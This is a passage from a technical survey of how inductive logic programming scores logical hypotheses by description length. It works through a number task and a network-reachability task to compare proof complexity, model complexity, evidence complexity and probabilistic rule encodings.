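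Carnap's preferred measure has the same limit but approaches it more slowly. In a domain of N numbers, "f(X)" starts with a probability of 1/(N + 1), and n positive examples raise that probability to (n + 1)/(N + 1). In a domain of a million, a hundred positive examples raise it to about 1 in 10,000. In an infinite domain, no finite number of examples raises it above 0.

Hutter and colleagues avoid this by requiring nonzero probabilities for hypotheses that could be true. They combine a form of this requirement with the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that f holds for every number to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that it holds for the first n numbers. They prove that some measures satisfy both requirements, and that a learner using such a measure can confirm universal hypotheses in the limit.

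A simple probability measure assigns half of the probability to the interpretation in which every number has f, and distributes the other half by tossing a fair coin for each number to decide whether it has f. After ten positive examples, the probability that every number has f is 1,024/1,025. This result depends on assigning half of the probability to that hypothesis in advance, and logic gives no reason to choose a half rather than a millionth.

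Hutter and colleagues note that knowledge seldom fixes the probability of every statement. They suggest choosing the distribution that agrees with what we know and adds the least information to some initial distribution. If the initial distribution gives all interpretations equal weight and we know that the prime rule is true, this method gives the probability of 1/2 for f(4). A different initial distribution gives a different number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares Carnap's measures to the beliefs of an agent who has not yet learned anything. These measures are priors, which someone has to choose before using the theory to encode data.

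Even a well-chosen measure may be impossible to compute. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines two conditions Hilary Putnam set for assigning probabilities to statements. The language should be rich enough for scientific hypotheses, which suggests it should include arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. The paper shows that if a measure of the usual kind gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define it. Such a formula would pick out the true statements as those with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this.

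Mercier and colleagues then replace truth with provability, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. An older remedy requires the probabilities to be definable only for combinations of simple statements such as f(2) and f(5). Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the general statements that were the reason for wanting the richer language. The number task avoids these problems only because its 1,024 interpretations can be listed.

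### The labels and the choice of examples

The calculations so far give probabilities to statements about f. A data set also records which numbers someone examined, and this can depend on f as well. The likelihood has two factors:

P(D|H) = P(examples|H) × P(labels|examples, H)

Encoding the data therefore takes bits to identify the examples and bits to give their labels. Sharma and colleagues' cost function has a separate term for each.

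Two observers could both report f(2) and f(5) but choose their examples differently. One draws two numbers at random and tests whether they have f. The draw has the same probability under every hypothesis, so only the labels are informative. The other searches for numbers with f and reports two of them at random, so the labels are always positive and only the choice of examples is informative. This observer could have reported six different pairs if f means prime and 45 if f holds of every number, so the report favours the primes by 7.5 to 1.

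The difference becomes much larger with more examples. Suppose the domain is the numbers 0 to 99, which include 25 primes, and the second observer reports 20 different numbers, all prime. Identifying them takes log2 C(25,20), or 15.7 bits, if f means prime, and log2 C(100,20), or 68.9 bits, if f is true of every number. The first observer is very unlikely to draw the same 20 primes, but the draw would be equally unlikely under both hypotheses, so it would not favour either.

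Muggleton's *Learning from Positive Data* compares two ways of sampling error-free data. It defines the generality g(H) of a hypothesis as the probability that the hypothesis covers a randomly drawn instance. If m positive examples are drawn independently from the true concept, every hypothesis that covers them has a posterior proportional to P(H)/g(H)^m, so the penalty for generality grows with each example. If the examples are instead drawn without regard to the concept and then labelled, all hypotheses that fit the labels have the same likelihood, and only the prior ranks them. In that case, negative examples limit generality by eliminating hypotheses that cover too much.

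Muggleton proves upper limits on the expected error under a particular prior. With m examples, the limit is (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m if all are positive and (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m if there are both positive and negative examples. For 100 examples, these limits are 11.5% and 10.7%, so losing the negative examples need not increase the error much. However, the first result assumes that no hypothesis covers instances with a total probability of more than one half, which excludes "f(X)" from the start.

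### Positive examples alone

Counting exceptions measures only the labels, because Quinlan and Rivest's receiver already has the examples. This is reasonable if the choice of examples had nothing to do with the classes, and negative examples then stop a hypothesis from covering too much. Without negative examples, false positives are impossible, so nothing in the cost discourages a hypothesis from accepting everything. For the 20 primes, the size-plus-errors costs are:

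| Hypothesis | Size | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(X) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(X) if prime(X) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a list of the 20 examples | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| empty | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Sharma and colleagues point out that, with positive examples only, the program that accepts everything is optimal under this cost. It makes no errors and is as short as any non-empty program. More data does not help, because after 1,000 positive examples "f(X)" would still have a cost of 1 and any rule with a condition would have a cost of at least 2. The 53-bit difference between the two hypotheses is not part of the comparison. With negative examples only, the empty hypothesis is optimal, with a cost of 0.

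Some languages do not allow a rule without conditions, which can hide the problem. In the number task, accepting everything would then take one rule for even numbers and one for odd numbers, four literals in all, so the prime rule would be shorter. But if the background contained a predicate number(X) that is true of every number, "f(X) if number(X)" would tie with the prime rule at two literals. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the background included that predicate.

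Another remedy is to count every unreported number as a negative example, under the closed-world assumption. With 20 of the 25 primes reported, the prime rule has five false positives and a cost of 7, while "f(X)" has 80 false positives and a cost of 81. The prime rule now has the lowest cost, but only because the observer reported most of the primes. With 13 reported, it has 12 false positives and a cost of 14, while the list and the empty hypothesis each cost 13. The prime rule needs at least 14 reported primes to have the lowest cost. With fewer, the remedy replaces a hypothesis that accepts every number with one that accepts only those already reported.

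Muggleton traces the difficulty to E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that positive examples alone cannot exactly identify even the regular languages, a simple class of formal languages. Whatever the examples, one can always propose the language that contains every sentence, which has a short description but covers too much, or the language that contains just the examples, which has a long description and covers too little. Muggleton therefore looks for a compromise between size and generality, because a cost based on size and errors cannot provide one when there are no negative examples.

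Conklin and Witten (1994), in *Complexity-Based Induction*, recommend their approach for problems where negative examples are scarce or unavailable. An earlier report with the same title distinguishes a logical setting, in which a theory entails a set of statements, from a probabilistic one, in which there is also a distribution over that set. The distribution specifies how likely each statement is to appear as an example, which entailment alone does not.

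### Exceptions as one choice among several

Hocquette and colleagues count exceptions, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to measure the description length of the data given a logical hypothesis. As an alternative, they cite a 1992 code by Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain, which uses Turing machines to measure the complexity of proofs.

The question was still open in July 2026, when Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, called the exceptions encoding "just one possible interpretation". They compare it with six other cost functions, which use only the numbers of false positives and false negatives and, in some cases, the size of the hypothesis. Some add these numbers, and others minimise them in a fixed order of priority. If all the examples are positive, "f(X)" minimises all seven functions. The three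 that ignore size rank it equal to every other hypothesis that covers the examples, including the prime rule and the list. The four that include size rank it above both.

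## Measuring the data by proofs or by possible observations

Two measures from the early 1990s can rank the prime rule above "f(X)" even when every example is positive, because they count the bits needed to identify the examples. Proof complexity is the number of bits needed to specify a proof of each example. Model complexity is the number of bits needed to pick the examples out of all the observations that the theory entails. In both cases the theory is an ordinary logic program, with no probabilities attached to its rules.

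### Encoding a proof

In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* (1992), Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain base their measure on a reference Turing machine. Its input tape holds the hypothesis and a set of proofs, from which the machine writes the examples on its output tape. Their test of significance is whether the hypothesis compresses the examples, meaning that the input is shorter than the output. They gave a fuller account in "The justification of logical theories based on data compression", a chapter of *Machine Intelligence 13* (1994).

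The machine can apply rules by itself, so the input only has to specify which rule or fact a proof uses where more than one would fit. With a uniform code, a choice among c alternatives takes log2 c bits. To derive f(5) from the prime rule, the machine starts with f(X). Only one rule has f in its head, so this step takes 0 bits. The next step uses a fact of the form prime(X). The background has four, so picking prime(5) takes 2 bits.

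A longer derivation involves more choices. Quinlan devised a learning task about a network of nine nodes, numbered 0 to 8, with ten one-way links. Node 0 links to nodes 1 and 3, node 3 to 2 and 4, node 4 to 5 and 6, and node 7 to 6 and 8. Node 1 links only to node 2, and node 6 only to node 8. The background lists the links, and the learner has to define reach(X,Y), which is true if a path leads from X to Y. There are 19 such pairs, and this program entails exactly those:

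reach(X,Y) if linked(X,Y)

reach(X,Y) if linked(X,Z), reach(Z,Y)

To prove reach(3,8), the machine follows the path 3→4→6→8:

| Goal | Choice | Alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach(X,Y) | second rule | 2 | 1 |
| linked(X,Z) | 3→4 | 10 | 3.32 |
| reach(4,Y) | second rule | 2 | 1 |
| linked(4,Z) | 4→6 | 2 | 1 |
| reach(6,Y) | first rule | 2 | 1 |
| linked(6,Y) | 6→8 | 1 | 0 |

The proof takes 7.32 bits, while naming the pair directly, as one of the 81 pairs of nodes, would take only 6.34 bits. Proofs from the program are shorter than direct naming for the ten pairs joined by a single link, which take 4.32 bits each. The proofs average 5.6 bits over all 19 pairs.

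If the machine made every choice at random, about 36% of its attempts would get stuck at a node with no outgoing link. These strings of choices use up codewords but correspond to no example, which wastes part of the code.

The machine can also handle noise. Muggleton and colleagues add correction codes that switch the truth values of noisy examples, so a mistaken label adds bits to the message instead of refuting the hypothesis.

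### Counting the possible observations

Conklin and Witten's model complexity, introduced in *Complexity-Based Induction*, ignores how a program derives its conclusions. Dowe, Ferri and colleagues, in *Applying MML to ILP* (2007), restate the definition. (David Dowe also co-wrote *Bayes not Bust!*, with a different team.) Let Q(T) be the extension of a theory T, the set of possible examples that it entails. If the theory entails every example in the data E, the data cost is

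log2 C(|Q(T)|, |E|)

where |Q(T)| and |E| are the numbers of statements in the two sets. The receiver can work out Q(T) from the theory and knows how many examples there are, so the sender only has to identify the selection. For the examples f(2) and f(5), the two measures give these data costs:

| Hypothesis | Size of Q(T) | Proof complexity | Model complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(X) | 10 | 2 × log2 10 = 6.64 | log2 C(10,2) = 5.49 |
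| f(X) if prime(X) | 4 | 2 × log2 4 = 4.00 | log2 C(4,2) = 2.58 |
| the two facts f(2) and f(5) | 2 | 2 × log2 2 = 2.00 | log2 C(2,2) = 0 |

The proofs take more bits in every row because the sender transmits them one by one, which also records their order and allows repeats. Under either measure, the data take the fewest bits with the pair of facts, but its program is longer because it has to specify both numbers.

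For programs without negation, the statements that have a proof are exactly the ones that are true in the smallest model. Both measures therefore apply to the same set of statements and differ only in how many bits they assign to a selection from it. Conklin and Witten compare the measures to the two standard ways of defining what a logic program means, through proofs and through models.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

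Kolmogorov had proposed a similar measure for binary strings in 1974, as the foundation for a kind of statistics without probabilities. A model in his theory is a finite set S of strings, and it fits the data x if x is a member. The data cost is log2 |S|, which is enough to give the position of x in a list of the members. Kolmogorov left only a short abstract on the subject, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, later worked out the theory. The structure function of x gives the lowest data cost available at each level of model complexity:

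h(k) = the smallest log2 |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k

Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and stops.

Model complexity has the same form. The data are a selection of |E| statements, and S is the set of all selections of that size from Q(T). S has C(|Q(T)|, |E|) members, so log2 |S| is Conklin and Witten's data cost.

The earlier string of 10,000 bits has 2,000 1s and no other pattern. One model of it is the set of all strings of that length with exactly 2,000 1s. Stating the number of 1s takes about 13 bits, and picking out the string from the set takes log2 C(10,000, 2,000), or 7,213 bits. Adding the string's first bit to the model, then its second, and so on would shrink the set further. Each addition lengthens the model by about one bit and shortens the description of the data by less than one bit on average. In Kolmogorov's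 abstract, data count as random in a positive sense if the structure function reaches some value at a low complexity and from then on falls by about one bit for each bit added to the model, whereas a real regularity makes it fall faster.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that this kind of two-part code selects models that fit well. They measure fit by the randomness deficiency, log2 |S| − K(x|S), which is small when the data are typical of the model in the sense that ideal MDL requires. Among the sets within any given limit on K(S), the one that minimises K(S) + log2 |S| has nearly the smallest deficiency. This result holds with certainty for the data at hand, not just with high probability, even if the true source is not among the models.

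ILP systems cannot rely on this guarantee directly. It is accurate only up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which can outweigh everything else in a small sample. It also depends on K, which no algorithm can compute. Finally, it covers every finite set, whereas an ILP system considers only the sets its rules can define.

### The length of the program

To compare whole messages, we also need program lengths in bits. Dowe and colleagues measure these with a code similar to the one in the 1994 chapter. The sender states the number of rules, describes the vocabulary, and then encodes the head, body and variables of each rule. A whole number n takes log* n bits, which is log2 n + log2 log2 n and so on, as long as the terms are positive, plus a constant 1.52. The number 1 takes 1.52 bits, 2 takes 2.52 and 19 takes 9.00.

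The network task has two predicates and nine node names. The fact reach(0,1) takes 1 bit for its predicate. Each argument takes 1 bit to mark it as a name rather than a variable, and log2 9 ≈ 3.17 bits to pick the name. Encoding that the fact has no conditions takes another 1.52 bits, for a total of 10.9 bits.

The recursive rule "reach(X,Y) if linked(X,Z), reach(Z,Y)" takes 3 bits for its head, which has one predicate and two variables. In the body, stating that there are two conditions takes 3.77 bits, and each condition takes another 3 bits. Stating how many different variables fill the rule's six variable places takes log2 6, or 2.58, bits. Three variables can fill six places in 540 ways if each appears at least once, so the arrangement takes log2 540, or 9.08, bits. The whole rule takes 24.4 bits, slightly more than two facts.

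We can apply this code to the number task, leaving out the description of the vocabulary because it is the same for every hypothesis. With four predicates and ten numbers, "f(X)" takes 6.0 bits, the prime rule 11.0 and the pair of facts 18.2. Adding the model complexity gives the total length for two, three and four examples:

| Hypothesis | 2 and 5 | 2, 5 and 7 | 2, 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
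| f(X) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| f(X) if prime(X) | 13.6 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| a list of the examples | 18.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 |

Two examples do not justify the prime rule. With three, its message is almost as short as that of "f(X)", and with all four primes it is the shortest. In the range 0 to 99, with 20 of the 25 primes as examples, its message is about 48 bits shorter than that of "f(X)". The size-plus-errors cost would still rank "f(X)" first.

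### Six theories of one network

Conklin and Witten used the network task to compare model complexity with proof complexity, and Dowe and colleagues reused it. The examples are all 19 reachable pairs, and each of the six candidate theories entails all of them. The next table combines Dowe and colleagues' published program lengths with code lengths for the data, calculated as above. If a pair has several proofs, only the shortest is counted.

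| Theory | Program | Proofs | Total with proofs | Selection | Total with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. every pair, "reach(X,Y)" | 16.2 | 120.5 | 136.6 | 60.4 | 76.6 |
| 2. a list of the 19 pairs | 224.4 | 80.7 | 305.1 | 0 | 224.4 |
| 3. the rule for single links and nine facts | 147.7 | 96.3 | 244.1 | 0 | 147.7 |
| 4. the rule for single links and "reach(X,Y) if linked(X,Z)" | 60.3 | 110.6 | 171.0 | 47.4 | 107.7 |
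| 5. rules for one and two links and four facts | 114.4 | 101.9 | 216.4 | 0 | 114.4 |
| 6. the recursive program | 67.6 | 106.1 | 173.7 | 0 | 67.6 |

With proofs, the order from shortest to longest message is 1, 4, 6, 5, 3, 2. With selection, it is 6, 1, 4, 5, 3, 2. These are the same two rankings that Dowe and colleagues report, and they took the one based on proofs from Conklin and Witten. (The published program lengths for theories 3 to 6 are 17 to 19 bits higher than the stated formulas give. Using the formulas instead changes neither ranking.)

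The recursive program is about 51 bits longer than the theory that every node reaches every other. Under model complexity it saves 60 bits on the data, because it entails the 19 pairs and nothing else. Under proof complexity it saves only 14. Dowe and colleagues point out that the proof code always encodes the examples, even if the receiver could derive all of them from the theory. A theory that is exactly right therefore saves no bits by excluding the other 62 pairs, except that the choices in its proofs take somewhat fewer bits to encode. This comparison supports Conklin and Witten's conclusion that model complexity seems an appropriate measure wherever one can apply it.

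The result counts less against proof complexity as a test of significance. Naming the 19 pairs without any theory takes 19 × 6.34 = 120.5 bits, which is less than any of the totals with proofs. By the 1992 criterion, none of the six theories compresses the data, so the test would not have accepted "every pair", but it would also have missed the correct theory.

### Several proofs of the same statement

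Two paths lead from node 0 to node 2. The proof of reach(0,2) through node 1 takes 5.32 bits, and the proof through node 3 takes 6.32 because node 3 has two outgoing links. A sender will use the shorter proof, so the longer one wastes a codeword. If the code gave the statement the combined probability of both proofs, encoding the statement would take 4.74 bits. Model complexity avoids this waste because reach(0,2) is one member of Q(T) however many proofs it has.

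Proof complexity also depends on how someone writes the program. Suppose we replace the recursive rule with

reach(X,Y) if reach(X,Z), reach(Z,Y)

The new program entails the same pairs and has the same length in Dowe and colleagues' code. But the proof of reach(0,8), along a path of four links, now takes 12.3 bits instead of 9.3, because it uses the recursive rule three times and the other rule four times. The proof also has five versions, depending on where one divides the path. Model complexity is the same for both programs. Someone who cares about the work of deriving each conclusion might want a measure that distinguishes them, but the extra bits do not reflect any difference in how well the programs fit the data.

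### Recursion and infinite extensions

Recursive rules often entail infinitely many statements. Dowe and colleagues use a program for even numbers, which in ordinary notation consists of the fact even(0) and the rule "even(X + 2) if even(X)". Each step of a proof is a choice between the two, so it takes one bit to encode. The proof of even(0) takes 1 bit, even(2) takes 2 and even(4) takes 3. Every even number therefore has a proof of finite length, but the length grows quickly. The proof of even(1000) takes 501 bits, while encoding the number 1,000 with Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers takes about 21.

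Model complexity gives no finite number of bits here, because there are infinitely many ways to choose three numbers from an infinite set. Restricting the observations to a finite range gives a finite number, but that number depends on the range. Picking three even numbers takes 14.3 bits if they must be below 100, 24.3 if below 1,000 and 54.2 if below a million. This dependence may not matter when comparing two general rules, because the rule that accepts every number needs about 3 bits more than the even rule, or one bit per example, whatever the range.

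A comparison with a list depends more on the range. The list has a data cost of 0, and if we write each number by repeatedly adding 1 to 0, as Dowe and colleagues do, the program has the same length whatever the range. As the range grows, the list eventually gives a shorter message than the even rule. Dowe and colleagues conclude that with infinite or sparse data, model complexity will favor "patchy" programs, which cover the examples piece by piece.

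### Exceptions

Model complexity has no code for an example that the theory doesn't entail. Conklin and Witten remedy this by adding the missing example to the theory as a fact, which takes many bits for an isolated error. If the examples are f(2), f(5) and f(9), adding f(9) to the prime rule lengthens the program by 8.8 bits and raises the number of entailed statements to five. Selecting the three examples from those five then takes log2 C(5,3), or 3.3 bits. The total is 23.2 bits, compared with 12.9 for "f(X)". Identifying 9 as an exception among the six non-primes would take only 2.6 bits, plus the bits needed to state that there is one exception.

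Model complexity does not penalize the opposite error, in which the theory entails something false. If the theory entails f(3) and the data do not include it, model complexity treats f(3) as unobserved. Even if someone has checked the number 3 and found that it lacks f, the formula cannot represent that finding. Sharma and colleagues object that Conklin and Witten's scheme is inefficient and cannot handle noisy data.

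Their own cost function also counts selections, but it counts the ways to choose some examples from the statements the hypothesis entails and the rest from those it does not. For the numbers 2, 3 and 5, the prime rule entails all three examples, so there are C(4,3) × C(6,0) = 4 selections, and encoding the choice takes 2 bits. The even rule entails only f(2), so there are C(5,1) × C(5,2) = 50 selections, and encoding the choice takes 5.6 bits. A separate term encodes the labels, so the negative label on 3 still counts against the prime rule.

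### Using the program to generate examples

Dowe and colleagues set out to combine the strengths of both measures. They have two further objections to model complexity. The first is that the data cost keeps growing with the number of examples, even if the data and Q(T) are very similar. But the cost eventually falls. For the 25 primes below 100, it rises to 22.3 bits at 12 examples, falls to 15.7 at 20 and reaches 0 at 25. The second objection is that the cost of adding an example depends heavily on how many there are already. The second prime adds 3.6 bits, and the twenty-fourth removes 3.6. This is reasonable if the receiver knows the number of examples in advance, because an almost complete selection leaves little to specify.

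Their alternative, evidence complexity, treats the program as a random generator of examples. Each rule for a predicate has the same probability, so even(0) has probability 1/2, even(2) has 1/4, even(4) has 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. In the network task, some sequences of choices cannot be completed into a proof, so the probabilities do not add up to 1, but one can rescale them. A proof may also leave a variable open. With the usual recursive definition of addition, proving 1 + 2 = 3 uses each of the two rules once, which has probability 1/4. The open variable must then be filled with the number 2, which has probability 1/8, so the statement has probability 1/32 and takes 5 bits.

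So far this matches proof complexity, but here the generator may not produce the same example twice. After each example, the code removes it and rescales the remaining probabilities. It then adds up the probabilities of every order in which the examples could have appeared. For even(0) and even(2), one order has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the other has 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The pair has probability 5/12 and takes 1.3 bits, compared with 3 bits for two separate proofs. Stating that there are two examples takes another 2.5 bits.

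If all the entailed statements are equally probable, this calculation reduces to counting the possible selections. A given set of three examples out of five has probability 1/C(5,3) = 1/10. In this case, evidence complexity agrees with model complexity, apart from the bits needed to state the number of examples. Evidence complexity also remains finite for infinite extensions.

In the network task, evidence complexity also ranks the recursive program first. It differs from model complexity only in placing theory 5 above theory 4, because it adds 10 bits for theories that entail more than the data: 9 bits to state that there are 19 examples and 1 bit to choose between listing the examples and listing the absent pairs. This raises theory 4 from 107.7 to 117.7 bits, above the 114.4 of theory 5. Dowe and colleagues give 130.7 for theory 4 because they count the bits needed to pick out the data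 from all 81 pairs, although this theory entails only 54. They also add nothing when the theory entails exactly the data. A receiver would need at least one bit to know this, but adding it would not change the ranking.

The second test is a set of eight sums, for which model complexity has no finite value because addition applies to infinitely many numbers. Under evidence complexity, the recursive definition of addition takes 61.3 bits in total and a list of the sums takes 134.9. Under proof complexity, the recursive definition takes 86.5 bits and the list takes 163.4. The test is only an illustration, since one of the eight sums is printed as 2 + 3 = 4, which the recursive definition does not entail.

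Evidence complexity still covers only positive examples, and Dowe and colleagues left negative ones to future work. It also depends on their choice to give rules equal probabilities. If the recursive rule for even numbers had probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, even(1000) would take 79 bits instead of 501, although the program would entail the same statements.

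## Turning a logical theory into a probability distribution

Evidence complexity gives rules equal probabilities by convention. Other researchers state an assumption about how the data arose, such as which examples an observer reports, how often each rule produces an example, or how often a label is wrong.

### Examples drawn from the extension

Muggleton's penalty for generality applies when a teacher draws positive examples at random from the target concept. In the number task, with all numbers equally likely, each example then takes 2 bits under the prime rule and 3.32 under "f(X)". The prime rule gains log2(10/4), or 1.32 bits, with every example. In general, apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis, the message for m examples has length

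L(H) + m log2 g(H)

where g(H) is the generality of H, the probability that it covers a random instance.

In Dowe and colleagues' code, the prime rule takes 5.0 bits more than "f(X)", so its message becomes the shorter one after four examples, the same number that model complexity needed. But repeats count in this code because the draws are independent, whereas model complexity uses a selection from the extension, which cannot contain the same number twice. If the fifth example is 7 again, the prime rule gains another 1.32 bits over "f(X)".

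The gain depends on how the examples came about:

| What the observer does | Gain of the prime rule per positive example |
|---|---|
| draws from the numbers with f, all equally likely | 1.32 bits |
| draws from the numbers with f, in a world where primes turn up 70% of the time anyway | 0.51 bits |
| draws from all ten numbers, then checks each for f | 0 bits |
| checks only primes | 0 bits |

A learner who wrongly assumes the first case can become very confident for no reason. Suppose that f holds of every number and the observer checks only primes. After 20 positive examples, the formula favours the prime rule by 26.4 bits, or odds of 90 million to one, ignoring the prior. The learner cannot discover the mistake from the examples, because they would look the same if the teacher had drawn them at random from the primes.

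Muggleton's ILP system, Progol4.2, estimates g(H) by generating random instances and counting how many the hypothesis covers. If it covers s′ out of s, the estimate is (s′ + 1)/(s + 2), which is again Laplace's formula. The generator copies the frequencies in the examples, so if half the moves in a chess task involve the queen, half the random moves do too. This is reasonable when an example has several parts, because the generator picks each part separately, and a hypothesis that restricts how the parts combine can still have low generality. It would not work for a property of single numbers. A generator that copied the frequencies in a sample of primes would produce only primes, so both hypotheses would have a generality close to 1 and the gain would disappear.

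Another difficulty is that generality is a property of a whole program, but Progol builds programs one rule at a time, so it has to extrapolate. If the first rule covers 30 of 120 examples and 5% of random instances, Progol assumes that the finished program will be four times as long and cover 20% of random instances.

The distribution over instances can matter more than the hypothesis. In a test on English grammar, about 4 in 10,000 random sentences fitted the target grammar. Muggleton changed the distribution so that half the sentences fitted, which reduces the target grammar's gain over the hypothesis "every sentence is grammatical" from about 11.3 bits per example to 1.

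Muggleton concedes that the method rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the learner can estimate the distribution over instances, which he considers fairly harmless because it requires only a program that defines the possible instances. The second, which worries him more, is that the learner's prior matches the probabilities with which the teacher picks a target. He left the effect of a mismatch to further research. The likelihood also makes no allowance for noise.

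Psychologists have used the same assumption to model how people learn. In *Learning and using relational theories*, Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum gave 18 adults sets of 15 letter pairs to memorise, with each set generated by a simple logical theory or by a list. (This is Noah Goodman, not the inventor of "grue".) The subjects then saw one further pair, containing a new letter, and listed other pairs they expected. The model gives a theory of c symbols a prior proportional to 2^−c, with an upper limit on length so that the priors have a finite sum. It treats the further pair as a random draw from all the pairs that contain the new letter, so the observed pair has a probability of 1/3 under a theory that allows three such pairs and 1/10 under one that allows ten. The model's predictions correlated with the subjects' answers at between 0.74 and 0.99 across the six sets. The experiment tests the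 prior and the sampling assumption together, so these correlations are only indirect evidence for either.

### Probabilities on the rules

Progol's generator is a stochastic logic program, a logic program with a number attached to each rule. It produces an example by starting from the predicate and choosing among its rules at random, with probabilities given by the numbers. Evidence complexity is the special case in which all the rules for a predicate have the same number. If the numbers can vary, they are part of the hypothesis, and the sender has to state them.

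The numbers can also absorb noise. Suppose that number(X) is true of all ten numbers, and consider this program:

0.9: f(X) if prime(X)

0.1: f(X) if number(X)

Each prime has a probability of 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.235 and takes 2.09 bits. Each of the other six numbers has a probability of 0.01 and takes 6.64 bits, so a stray non-prime adds a few bits but doesn't refute the hypothesis. Twenty draws of primes and one stray 9 take 48.4 bits with this program and 69.8 with "f(X)".

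But without its numbers, the program implies that f holds of everything, which makes the rule about primes redundant. All the information about primes is in the figures 0.9 and 0.1. A short message is therefore evidence for a claim about frequencies, which differs from the logical rule "every prime has f".

Castillo Andreu's thesis, *An MML-based tool for evaluating the complexity of (stochastic) logic theories* (2012), presents a code for such programs, along with software that applies it. Three of the four people who wrote the paper on evidence complexity supervised the thesis. The code covers a program's vocabulary, rule heads, bodies and variables. The thesis also adds a way to encode rational numbers, which a sender needs for probabilities such as 1/13.

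Castillo Andreu illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. A program with four rules for the suits, each with probability 1/4, and thirteen rules for the ranks, each with probability 1/13, gives every card a probability of 1/52. Someone then removes the 8 of hearts, the 7 of diamonds and the 6 of spades. The same rules with new probabilities, such as 13/49 for clubs and 12/49 for hearts, describe the remaining deck slightly better, though not accurately. Because the program chooses suit and rank separately, it still gives the missing 8 of hearts a probability of 1.5%.

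The average code length per card shows whether such a change is worth making:

| Deck | Original numbers | Adjusted numbers | Saving per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| three cards missing | 5.700 bits | 5.690 bits | 0.010 bits |
| all clubs missing | 5.700 bits | 5.285 bits | 0.415 bits |

If the adjusted numbers took ten more bits to state, the sender would have to transmit about 960 cards in the first case, but only 25 in the second, before the savings made up for the extra bits. Without clubs, the program also needs one fewer rule.

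A stochastic logic program gives the probability that a statement will turn up as an example, not the probability that the statement is true. Under the program above, f(5) turns up in 23.5% of draws, but the program gives no probability that 5 lacks f, so it cannot encode a negative label. Sharma and colleagues note that Castillo Andreu's cost function, model complexity and evidence complexity all have this limitation.

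### A program inside two noisy rules

Sharma and colleagues therefore attach probabilities to truth instead. They use ProbLog, a probabilistic version of the programming language Prolog, in which the number on a rule is the probability that the rule applies. Their learner first finds an ordinary program and renames the predicate it defines, say from f to φ. It then adds two rules that connect φ to f. For the prime rule, the result is:

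φ(X) if prime(X)

0.88: f(X) if φ(X)

0.14: f(X) if not φ(X)

A prime has f with probability 0.88, and any other number has it with probability 0.14. The paper calls the first probability θ+ and the second 1 − θ−, so θ− is 0.86. The original program is right about a statement it entails with probability θ+, and about one it does not entail with probability θ−. Both must exceed 0.5, so the wrapped program always makes the same predictions as the original.

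The paper also describes the construction as a wrapper that leaves the predictions unchanged. But the wrapper does change what a high posterior means. The negative example f(3) refutes "every prime has f" but is compatible with "a prime has f with probability 0.88", and the message encodes the second statement. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a useful classifier, but someone who wants to know whether a law holds without exception cannot determine that from the message length.

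### The message for the number task

The receiver knows the background facts and the ten possible examples, but not which three numbers are in the sample or what their labels are. The paper works out the message for the positive examples f(2) and f(5) and the negative example f(3):

| Part of the message | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the conditions into rules | log2 1 | 0 |
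| Choice of the predicate prime | log2(16/4) | 2.0 |
| Arrangement of the variables | log2 1 | 0 |
| The parameters θ+ and θ− | MML code for probabilities | 6.5 |
| Coverage: the program entails all three examples | −log2 0.081 | 3.6 |
| **Hypothesis cost** | | **12.1** |
| Which three of the four entailed numbers are in the sample | log2 C(4,3) | 2.0 |
| Labels | −log2(0.88² × 0.12) | 3.4 |
| **Data cost** | | **5.4** |
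| **Total** | | **17.5** |

The first three parts make up the syntax cost. One condition has only one possible arrangement. Three conditions can form one, two or three rules, so specifying the arrangement takes log2 3, or 1.6 bits. Ten conditions have 42 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 5.4 bits. The code leaves out the total number of conditions, on the grounds that stating it takes the same number of bits for every hypothesis. That can be true only if programs have a maximum size, since no uniform code covers all whole numbers.

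The parameters take more bits than any other part. The learner estimates them with a standard approximation to strict MML, which uses fewer bits for values that the prior favours. In this example, the prior has about as much weight as ten correct classifications and one error, so θ+ is 0.88 even though the program is right about only two of the three examples.

Here the user supplies the noise rate in the form of that prior. In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues used a prior that expects one error in about a million examples for noiseless tasks and one in about 5,000 for noisy ones. They acknowledge that MDL does not require the user to make such a choice, and they propose searching over many data sets for default priors that work well in noisy domains.

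The coverage part encodes how many of the examples the program entails, which is needed because the labels of entailed examples use θ+ and those of the others use θ−. The code gives accurate programs a higher probability, so this part takes fewer bits when the number is close to the number of positive examples. The prime rule entails all three examples, so it classifies both positive ones correctly and the negative one incorrectly. With an error rate of 0.1, this has a probability of 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits. A program that entails exactly two of the examples would need only 0.4 bits for this part.

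The paper counts coverage as part of the hypothesis, but coverage describes the sample. Moving it to the data cost changes the two subtotals to 8.5 and 9.0 bits and leaves the total at 17.5. The code also wastes some bits. A receiver who can decode the coverage must already know that two of the three examples are positive. Since the theory entails all three, the sender only has to identify the negative one, which takes log2 3, or 1.6 bits, instead of 3.4.

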